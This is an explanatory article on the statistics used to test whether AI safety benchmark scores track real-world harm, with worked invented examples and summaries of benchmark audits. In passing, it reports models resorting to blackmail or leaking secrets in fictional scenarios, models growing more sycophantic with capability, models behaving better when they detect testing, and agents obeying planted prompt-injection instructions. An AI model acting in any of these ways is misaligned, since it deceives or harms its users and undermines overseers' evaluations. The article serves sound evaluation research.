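# Nonlinear dependence tests and the validity of AI safety benchmarks

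## What does it mean for a benchmark to track hazard?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring an AI model's responses. Developers run benchmarks before release to estimate how often a model will help with a dangerous request, demean a social group or deceive its user. The scores influence release decisions, procurement guidelines and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model), but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people rarely audit what the scores measure.

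The quantity of interest is hazard, meaning the frequency or severity of the harm that a model causes or enables in use. Researchers usually check the link between benchmark score and hazard with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that can be close to zero even when one quantity depends heavily on the other. Other measures, such as distance correlation and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), respond to relations of any shape. Whether they can help validate a benchmark depends on what relation between score and hazard a valid benchmark would show.

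The following example uses invented numbers. Five language models have taken the same benchmark, on which a higher score means safer behaviour. All five have been in public use long enough for an auditor to read a large random sample of real conversations and count the harmful responses.

| Model | Benchmark score | Harmful responses per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 34 |
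| C | 80 | 14 |
| D | 85 | 24 |
| E | 90 | 8 |

### Three meanings of "tracks"

Someone who concludes from this table that the benchmark tracks hazard could mean only that the score contains some information about hazard. Anyone who learns a model's score should then revise their expectations about its hazard, but the revision could take any form.

A stronger claim is that higher scores go with lower hazard. The five models in the table form ten pairs, and in eight of them the model with the higher score has the lower hazard. The exceptions are the pairs A and B, and C and D.

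A regulator or an insurer would most like to claim that the score predicts how much harm to expect. The table gives weaker support for this claim. The best-fitting straight line drops by about 1.1 harmful responses for each extra point of score, and it predicts 22 harmful responses for model C, where the auditor counted 14.

A lower benchmark score can correctly indicate less harm without showing how much less. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 need not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has validated the scale against real outcomes. They also show that exposure depends on how common each type of query is. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity, roughly a twofold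 difference. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, however, hateful or toxic queries are nearly three times as common as queries about self-harm. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives about 1 exposure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity. These figures estimate only frequency, whereas safety engineers define risk as likelihood combined with severity, and one exposure may do far more damage than another.

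A score can also predict the amount of hazard when a higher score doesn't always mean a safer model. Suppose the auditor had counted 4, 22, 28, 22 and 4 harmful responses for models A to E. Perhaps A is too weak to give anyone much dangerous help, while E is capable and well trained. A curve through these points predicts hazard perfectly from the score, but "higher is safer" is false for the lower half of the range, where hazard rises with the score.

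The two claims are more closely related when a forecast is already in units of hazard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those responses to predict the rate after release. They judge the predictions separately on whether a given misbehaviour became more or less common, as forecast (directional accuracy), and on how close the forecast was to the realised rate (rate calibration). They note that a well-calibrated forecast would also get the direction right. There is no such guarantee for a benchmark score in arbitrary points.

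### Criterion and convergent validity

AI researchers have borrowed the term "criterion validity" from psychology, where it means evidence that a score relates to an outcome measured outside the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which we can observe directly, from a construct such as "trustworthiness", which we can measure only through proxies. They divide criterion validity into predictive validity, where the score predicts a later outcome, and concurrent validity, where it agrees with another validated assessment under the same conditions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity for AI systems as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. The right-hand column of the table above is the criterion.

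Convergent validity is evidence that a score agrees with other tests meant to measure the same thing. It is much easier to gather because it needs no data from deployment. However, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition from the social sciences under which the other tests should already be valid, and few such tests exist for AI. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, faced this problem when they compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Any single benchmark they chose as a reference might have been invalid, so they measured agreement within groups of benchmarks said to measure similar concepts.

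Agreement between benchmarks does not measure hazard. Two refusal tests might rank models identically because both reward a model that refuses everything, but that model's users may go elsewhere. Hazard is hard to measure, however. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, but did not grade them on criterion validity because no gold-standard measures of those properties exist.

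Even a filled column needs checking. Williams and colleagues come closer to measuring hazard than most, but they count misbehaviour as graded by another AI model. Their conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business accounts, programmatic access and chats with file attachments. The resulting count is a reasonable criterion for some purposes, but not for automated cyberattacks, for example. Wallach and colleagues make the general point that evidence of validity in one context does not carry over to another, so researchers have to gather it again.

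### What counts as one case

Each row of the imagined table is a model, but it could equally be a category of misbehaviour within one model, or a single conversation. The correlation can differ in size, and even in sign, depending on what the rows represent.

The classic warning comes from the 1930 US census. States with a larger share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy. The sociologist William Robinson calculated a correlation of −0.53, which later researchers corrected to −0.46. Across individuals, however, the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born residents were more literate.

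Language-model data can behave in the same way. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of inference tasks in African languages, relates statistics of a model's internal representations to changes in its output. When the analysis controlled for language, one statistic's correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127, and another's fell from +0.296 to +0.061. Anyone choosing between the two by their pooled correlations would have picked the second, which has the weaker correlation once language is controlled for.

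Among the strongest published results is the correlation of 0.91 that Williams and colleagues report between the logarithms of predicted and realised misbehaviour rates. They computed it over 60 pairs, each combining one of 20 misbehaviour categories with one of three model releases. The correlation could be high largely because some misbehaviours are common in every release and others are rare in every release. A method could predict that pattern and still fail to identify the safer of two models. The correlation also doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated, because it would still be 0.91 if every forecast had been ten times lower.

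The unit also determines the sample size. The OpenAI study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, but a question about models has only as many cases as there are models. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, quotes a formula from survey statistics for the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks the effective sample size. The formula is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is how strongly answers within a cluster resemble one another. With 1,000 answers per model and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is about 101, so each model's answers provide about as much information as ten independent ones. *GYROval* also notes that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

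### Correlation and independence

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. For n pairs of observations (xᵢ, yᵢ) with means x̄ and ȳ, the sample value is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The Pearson correlation measures how well a sloping straight line fits the points, and it equals 1 or −1 when they lie exactly on the line. For the five models in the table, it is −0.79.

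Rank correlation uses only the order of the cases. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, and for the table it is −0.80. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (2 − 8)/10, or −0.6. Both equal −1 whenever hazard always falls as the score rises, whether along a line or a curve, so they suit the claim about direction better than Pearson's coefficient does. They are also less sensitive to outliers. In *Statistical dependence*, Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018) simulated 500 points and then added three outliers, which moved Pearson's coefficient from −0.53 to −0.36 but Spearman's only from −0.52 to −0.49.

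The claim about information requires a broader concept than correlation, namely dependence. Score X and hazard Y are independent if the probability distribution of hazard is the same at every score. In symbols, P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ B) = P(X ∈ A) · P(Y ∈ B) for all sets of values A and B. Otherwise they are dependent. Independence implies zero correlation if the variances are finite, but variables with zero correlation can still be dependent.

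The textbook counterexample is Y = X², with X distributed symmetrically around zero. X determines Y completely, but their covariance is zero because the rising half of the curve cancels the falling half. In symbols, the covariance is E(X³) − E(X)·E(X²), and symmetry makes both E(X³) and E(X) zero. Rank correlations also miss the dependence. Tjøstheim and colleagues drew 500 points from Y = X² plus random noise and obtained −0.001 for Pearson's coefficient, −0.03 for Spearman's and −0.02 for Kendall's. The imagined hazards of 4, 22, 28, 22 and 4 are the same example upside down, since they equal 28 − 0.24 × (score − 80)², and all three coefficients are exactly zero for them. The joint normal distribution is the one familiar case in which zero correlation guarantees independence, and benchmark scores and harm rates need not be jointly normal.

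### Testing with a shuffled column

Five unrelated pairs of numbers can produce a correlation as strong as −0.79 by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis, here independence, were true. The permutation test obtains it with almost no assumptions. The test computes the statistic on the real data, then repeatedly shuffles the hazard column, so that each model receives some model's hazard at random, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (2019) calls this the default in almost every method of testing independence, and it works with any statistic.

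Five models allow only 120 possible arrangements, few enough to check them all. Eighteen give a coefficient of at least 0.79 in absolute value, so the p-value is 18/120, or 0.15, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The same coefficient from ten models would have a p-value of about 0.007 under the standard formula for normal data.

The difference is in power, the probability that a test detects a relation of a given kind and size when it exists. Power rises with the number of cases and the strength of the relation, and it also depends on whether the statistic responds to the relation's shape.

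### Two kinds of null result

A Pearson correlation can therefore be nonsignificant for two different reasons. The population value (the value that an unlimited supply of comparable models would give) may be zero even though score and hazard depend on each other, in which case a different statistic or a fitted curve is needed. Or the population value may be well away from zero, but the sample is too small or the hazard measurements too noisy for the estimate to reach significance. In that case, more models or better measurement would help, and a more general statistic may make matters worse because it spreads its statistical power over many shapes of relationship.

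More data does not fix the first problem, and the permutation test makes it easy to misdiagnose. Shuffling destroys every kind of dependence, so the test is exact for the hypothesis of independence but not for the hypothesis of zero correlation. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, show that in large samples of uncorrelated but dependent quantities, the variance of the coefficient in the original data is τ² times its variance in the shuffled data, where τ² = E[(X − μ_X)²(Y − μ_Y)²] / (σ_X² σ_Y²), μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. For Y = X² with X standard normal, τ² is 5, so a two-sided test at the 5% level will be significant about 38% of the time, whether there are a thousand cases or a million. The rejection is correct because the quantities are dependent, but an analyst who reads it as a trend will report a rising trend in some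 samples and a falling one in others. To test for zero correlation itself, the analyst can studentize the coefficient, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error, before shuffling.

Readers of a published null result often cannot tell which situation applies. For example, if the correlation between score and hazard is 0.05 across a dozen models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.61. That range is compatible with a substantial linear relation in either direction, a perfect hump-shaped relation, or no relation.

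## How are safety benchmarks validated today?

Researchers who audit safety benchmarks mostly use Spearman's rank correlation rather than Pearson's, and mostly compare benchmarks with one another or with general ability. Very few compare scores with harm in real use, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. Spearman's coefficient already detects curved relations that never change direction, so distance correlation and HSIC could additionally detect only relations that do change direction or that affect the spread of hazard. Both also need a measure of hazard, which most audits don't have.

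### Where Pearson's coefficient is still in use

Researchers still commonly use Pearson's coefficient for the narrow task of checking whether an automated grader agrees with people. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), six graduate students re-rated how harmful a model's responses were, and their average ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *DialogGuard* (2025) compares automated risk scores with human labels using both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. Results like these support the grading of individual responses, but they don't show whether the benchmark's prompts resemble what users ask or how much harm a bad response does.

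The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can decide whether a study reports a finding. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) correlates a statistic computed from the internal activations of 14 models with how often each model complied with 20 test prompts. Pearson's coefficient is −0.55 (p = 0.043) and Spearman's is −0.42 (p = 0.13), so only Pearson's is significant at the usual 5% level. The two estimates are fairly similar, and 14 models are too few to tell which describes the relation better.

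### Comparisons with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for later work in *Safetywashing*, which compared safety scores with general capability. They started with 14 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning, standardised the scores, and computed the Spearman correlation between every pair. The leading eigenvector of that correlation matrix gives each benchmark a weight, which is larger the more the benchmark correlates with the others. A model's "capabilities score" is the sum of its weighted scores. This score accounted for 71% of the variance in benchmark scores among 22 chat models and 72% among 24 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

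They then took the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, choosing it over Pearson's because outliers are a concern with many models and varied benchmarks. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.83 for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 0.80 for the ETHICS tests of moral judgement. It was −0.73 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. For WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which lower accuracy counts as safer, it was about −0.87. The correlation also differed between base and chat models. On HarmBench's requests for help with cybercrime, it was −0.50 among base models and −0.07 among chat models.

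Ren and colleagues concluded that many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability, so their scores would rise as models grew even if nobody worked on safety. They recommended that new benchmarks report their correlation with capability and aim to keep it low.

That advice is about where to direct research effort, and it doesn't settle whether a benchmark tracks hazard. If more capable models mislead their users less often, TruthfulQA could correlate strongly with both capability and hazard. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark tracks hazard either, since a test made of pure noise would also have one. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation may indicate a flawed dataset. When validating a benchmark, it is best to treat capability as a third variable that could create or hide a correlation between score and hazard.

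### Comparisons with other safety benchmarks

Desai and colleagues made the broadest comparison among benchmarks, starting with 56, of which 39 concern safety. They excluded four on which the models' scores barely differed and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models.

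Benchmarks said to measure the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed fairly consistently, but correlations among safety benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Responses to individual questions showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted held-out responses for pairs of benchmarks using either one underlying trait for both or a separate trait for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate traits improved the predictions by 0.012 for pairs that shared a capability concept and by 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety concept.

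Having the same score format explained agreement between benchmarks better than testing the same concept did. In a regression on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.28 for sharing a score format and 0.14 for sharing a concept. The formats were multiple choice, free responses matched against a fixed label, and free responses graded by a language model. When the analysis distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the one for concept fell to −0.06. Two refusal benchmarks could therefore agree partly because they use similar graders.

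A benchmark can also be mislabeled. BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a new commercial model. Its accuracy score ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

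Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, rank models no more consistently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four such benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would give on average.

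Weak agreement need not mean that a benchmark is badly made. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like bias may have several dimensions, and the benchmarks in the agent study cover different risks. It does limit how well the benchmarks can all predict the same hazard. For benchmarks X and Y and hazard H, measured on the same models, the three rank correlations must satisfy

r(X,Y) ≥ r(X,H) · r(Y,H) − √[(1 − r(X,H)²)(1 − r(Y,H)²)]

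If two benchmarks have a rank correlation of zero with each other, they cannot both have a rank correlation above 0.71 with the same hazard. If each had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the hazard, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. A developer who cites two uncorrelated benchmarks as evidence about one hazard is overrating at least one of them, or is really concerned with two hazards.

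### Four agent benchmarks on the same models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked in *Safety, or Just Capability?* whether one agent-safety score can substitute for another when a developer chooses a model. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the data it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes at a user's request. R-Judge gave valid results for 21 models, InjecAgent for 22, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only 5. Eighteen models had valid results on all of the first three.

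With only seven models, the analysis had shown a trade-off between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as harmless. The Spearman correlation was −0.64, but with all 18 models it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The 18-model estimate is also uncertain, because it ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models are left out at a time.

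The two scores may be related despite their rank correlation of +0.02. The five models with the highest AgentHarm safety include the two with the lowest R-Judge specificity and the two with the highest. A parabola fitted to the 18 published pairs of scores accounts for about 40% of the variance in AgentHarm safety, compared with less than 3% for a straight line. This is only a hint, because a curve chosen after looking at the points will tend to fit well, and the left side of this one depends heavily on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. But an audit based on rank correlations cannot detect this kind of pattern.

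The results also depend on which metric the analyst uses. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labels everything unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. The choice of metric also changes how strongly R-Judge correlates with capability. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is 0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records) and 0.16 for specificity (accuracy on safe records alone).

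Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success at simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. They used partial correlations to remove the influence of general ability. They ranked the models on the safety score, on each outcome and on a composite of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, then regressed the first two sets of ranks on the third and correlated what was left over.

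| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge composite (ordinary correlation) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity (partial) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy (partial) | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent robustness (partial) | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm safety (partial) | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

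In the top row, models with more knowledge did better at the tasks but resorted to blackmail or leaks more often, which complicates the conclusion of *Safetywashing*. The second link is fragile, as it weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models.

Only the partial correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks is clearly different from zero, at +0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, from resampling developers). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as convergent validity, not as evidence of general safety.

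The other partial correlations are inconclusive because the panel is small. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. (A later section calculates how many models other tests need.) The R-Judge result of +0.37 for blackmail and leaks could reflect a useful relation or none at all. Wang and colleagues also state that none of the three outcomes estimates harm in deployment. This is the most thorough recent audit of its kind, but the closest it comes to a hazard column is a set of fictional scenarios.

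### When failure counts as safety

AgentHarm's grader checks how many steps of a harmful task an agent has completed. The safety score is one minus the average share of steps completed and doesn't factor in whether the agent refused. A model that tries to commit fraud and fails can therefore score as well as one that refuses.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89. It also has the lowest R-Judge specificity, at 0.04, and answers only 30% of GPQA's science questions correctly. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from incompetence. Weak models don't always score well on safety, though. Mistral Nemo does slightly worse on GPQA, at 28%, and its AgentHarm safety score is only 0.35.

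InjecAgent has a related problem, because some models produce output that its scorer cannot parse. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items. It resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those, but its score over all 300 items would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More knowledgeable models tended to produce valid output more often, so the rule for scoring invalid output favours some kinds of model over others.

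A model can also appear safer in a language it understands poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports results for six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. On requests for harmful instructions, attacks succeeded 27% of the time in English and 12% in Yoruba. The models refused 52% of those requests in English but 12% in Yoruba, where they often failed to understand the question. The Pearson correlation between refusal and attack success was weaker in Yoruba (−0.41) than in English (−0.84) or Pidgin (−0.97).

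Counting a model's failed attempts at harm as safe behavior is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure the harm the model does today, since a failed fraud may hurt nobody. But it is misleading as a measure of the model's willingness to do harm, which matters once someone gives the same model better tools or instructions. It can also produce the hump-shaped relation described in the previous section.

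### Scores near the ceiling

Many safety benchmarks have become so easy that they can't distinguish between current models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages several tests into one score. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. The average pass rate across the leaderboard's models is between 92% and 94% on three of these datasets and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

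*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds similar crowding on one of the three easy datasets, Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of 77 models score above 0.95. When scores are this close, chance differences between models make up more of the variation, and any correlation with hazard shrinks towards zero. The small gaps that remain could still matter. If the scores are pass rates, a model that scores 0.957 fails 43 times as often as one that scores 0.999.

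Both papers use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's ability, the item's difficulty and how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. On Anthropic Red Team, it spreads the 67 models with crowded raw scores over abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. But across the benchmarks in that study, the estimated abilities rank the models almost exactly as the raw scores do, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 1.00, so using them instead would hardly change a rank correlation with hazard. It could change Pearson's coefficient considerably, because that depends on the spacing between scores, but nobody has shown that the spacing between estimated abilities matches differences in harm any better than the spacing between raw scores.

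HarmBench still separates the models, but its score combines several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* fitted item response models to the results of 81 AI models on 398 items and tested their predictions on held-out responses. The best version with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with three. The three abilities covered direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on having memorised it.

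A quarter of HarmBench's items concern copyright, so a model could gain several points by reproducing fewer song lyrics without becoming less likely to help with a cyberattack. If an analyst compared the total score with the rate of cyberattacks, the copyright items would add variation unrelated to the outcome and weaken the correlation. Scoring each kind of request separately would help more than using a different correlation coefficient.

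### From scores to harm

Few studies have hazard data to use, and a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues explains why. They describe benchmarks as proxies of proxies, because the designer first turns an idea such as safety into a set of prompts and then reduces the responses to a number. In 79% of the benchmarks, that number is mainly or only a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Of all the benchmarks, 68% use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response, and 81% cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance. The reviewers describe their counts as indicative.

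These choices matter for validation because hazard includes severity. A pass rate could favour a model that rarely gives usable instructions for a weapon over one that often produces mild insults. Yu and colleagues found that few benchmark designers had tried to calibrate scores against real-world outcomes. Their main exception is MEDFAIR, which links fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

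Some researchers have narrowed their claims accordingly. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a way to validate safety comparisons between models when no labelled test exists for the language and setting, as in the Norwegian public sector. The method supports using differences in score as evidence when comparing models. The paper states that this doesn't prove the scores reflect real-world safety, and leaves it to the organisation deploying the model to establish that.

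The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. The report gives several causes. Models can find shortcuts to the right answer in multiple-choice tests, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave better when tested. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a request might be phrased. In one study, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around safety training.

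Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Neither distance correlation nor Spearman's coefficient would find a link between score and hazard in a comparison like that, because the hazard changed while the score hardly did.

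## When does Pearson's correlation miss a real link?

Even if an auditor has a reliable measure of hazard for every model, Pearson's correlation will miss some relations between score and hazard. Lehmann (1966), in *Some Concepts of Dependence*, observed that statisticians usually design tests of association, including rank tests, for relations in which large values of one quantity go consistently with large values of the other, or consistently with small ones. If models with higher scores cause less harm on average, the relation is of this kind, and a short derivation shows that the population correlation cannot be zero.

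### Only average hazard enters the covariance

Let X be the benchmark score, Y the hazard, and m(x) the average hazard of models with score x. The covariance is E(XY) − E(X)·E(Y). Among models that share the score x, the average of XY is x·m(x). Averaging over all scores gives E(XY) = E(X·m(X)), and by the same reasoning E(Y) = E(m(X)). Therefore

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, m(X))

The scatter of individual models around the average Y for their score does not affect the covariance. It does increase the standard deviation of Y, which is in the denominator of Pearson's coefficient, so it shrinks the coefficient but cannot make it zero.

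Now suppose that average hazard falls steadily, meaning that it never rises with the score and drops somewhere in the range that models occupy. Pick two models independently, with scores X and X′. Then

2·Cov(X, m(X)) = E[(X − X′)(m(X) − m(X′))]

The model with the higher score has a lower or equal average hazard, so the product is negative or zero. Its expectation can be zero only if the product is always zero, which would make m flat. Chebyshev and Hoeffding are credited with this inequality, and *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) states it with the exact condition for equality.

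If the population correlation is exactly zero but score and hazard are still dependent, average hazard either stays flat as the score rises or changes direction. A nonlinear test could detect that change in direction, or a change in something other than the average, such as the spread. It could not find that better scores go with less harm on average, because Pearson's coefficient would then be negative.

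Pearson's coefficient can detect some curved relations, although textbooks commonly say that it captures only linear ones. Van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations*, call the textbook view a myth and give examples of curved relations that never change direction for which tests of dependence work better with Pearson's coefficient than with Spearman's or Kendall's. Ai, in *Adjust Pearson’s r to Measure Arbitrary Monotone Dependence*, explains that the coefficient understates such relations because its denominator is the largest covariance that two quantities with those variances could have, which a curved relation usually cannot reach. Ai divides instead by the largest covariance that the same two sets of values can give, found by sorting both sets and pairing them in order. The resulting "rearrangement correlation" is 1 or −1 for every relation that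 never changes direction, and it always has the same sign as Pearson's coefficient.

A further statistic can distinguish a flat average from one that changes direction. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*, use the martingale difference divergence (MDD), whose square is

MDD² = −E[(Y − μ)(Y′ − μ)·|X − X′|]

where μ is the average hazard of all models and (X′, Y′) is a second, independently chosen model. The MDD is zero only if average hazard is the same at every score. For the invented hump-shaped hazards of 4, 22, 28, 22 and 4, treated as a whole population, the covariance is zero but MDD² is 144. If both are zero and the quantities are still dependent, the score is related to the spread or the extremes of hazard and not to its average.

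A small correlation is harder to interpret than a correlation of exactly zero. *Improved distance correlation estimation* (2024) cites a proof that, for any Pearson correlation strictly between −1 and 1, distance correlation can take any value between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore compatible with strong dependence, and average hazard may even fall steadily.

Pearson's correlation can miss a real link when the drop in the average outcome occurs near the edge of the score range. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a theorem by Yitzhaki showing that the slope of the best-fitting line is a weighted average of the local slopes of m, the curve that gives the average outcome at each score. The weights are positive, peak at the average score and shrink to zero at both ends. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight at score x is 6x(1 − x),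 so the middle half of the range gets 69% of the weight and the lowest tenth gets less than 3%. On a safety benchmark, all the dangerous models may score in that lowest tenth.

### A threshold in the score

A dangerous ability can be close to all-or-nothing. Yu and colleagues give the example of weapon design, where GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs that GPT-2 cannot. On a test like WMDP, where more capable models get worse safety scores, perhaps only the models with the lowest scores are capable enough to cause a particular harm.

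In a constructed version of this threshold link, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model causes 1 unit of harm if its score is below q, and otherwise none. Average harm is q, and the average of XY is q²/2, so the covariance is q²/2 − q/2, or −q(1 − q)/2. The variance is 1/12 for the scores and q(1 − q) for the harms. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r = −√(3q(1 − q))

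| Share of models that are hazardous (q) | Size of Pearson's correlation | Chance that 20 random models include no hazardous one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | 0.52 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 82% |

The score determines the harm completely in every row. The correlation of 0.17 in the last row is the largest possible when scores are evenly spread and the harm is confined to 1% of models, because the scores and harms are already paired in sorted order. For such a harm, an auditor who required a correlation of at least 0.5 would reject every benchmark with evenly spread scores, even one that predicts the harm perfectly.

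Spearman's coefficient equals Pearson's here, so it does no better. Harm takes only two values, so replacing them with ranks only rescales them, and the evenly spread scores are already equivalent to ranks. Neither coefficient depends on how bad the harm is, so the correlation is 0.17 whether each hazardous model sends one rude reply or causes a thousand deaths.

The last column of the table shows a different problem. When q is 5%, a sample of 20 models has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of containing no hazardous models. Every hazard in such a sample is zero, so no test can detect a link between score and hazard. In real data, background noise would make the hazards vary slightly, and the auditor would probably report that score and hazard are unrelated.

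Another 38% of samples contain exactly one hazardous model. Shuffling can assign its harm to only 20 different models, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/20, whatever statistic it uses. The test can get below the usual 5% level only in the 26% of samples that contain two or more hazardous models.

### Rare disasters among high scorers

Average harm can also be the same at every score while the worst outcomes all come from one end of the scale. In another constructed example, there are two equally large groups of models. Each low-scoring model always causes 1 unit of harm. Each high-scoring model causes no harm with probability 0.99 and 100 units with probability 0.01. A benchmark that counted harmful outcomes without weighing their severity would rate the high-scoring group as far safer.

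Both groups cause 1 unit of harm on average, so the covariance and Pearson's coefficient are zero. But the standard deviation of harm is zero among the low scorers and about 10 among the high scorers, and every disaster comes from a high scorer. A link like this, in which the spread of harm changes with the score, is called heteroscedastic.

The average of a non-negative quantity such as harm equals the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level. For levels between 0 and 1, a high scorer's probability of exceeding the level is 0.99 lower than a low scorer's. For levels between 1 and 100, it is 0.01 higher. The areas of these differences are 0.99 × 1 and 0.01 × 99, so they cancel, and average harm is the same for high and low scorers.

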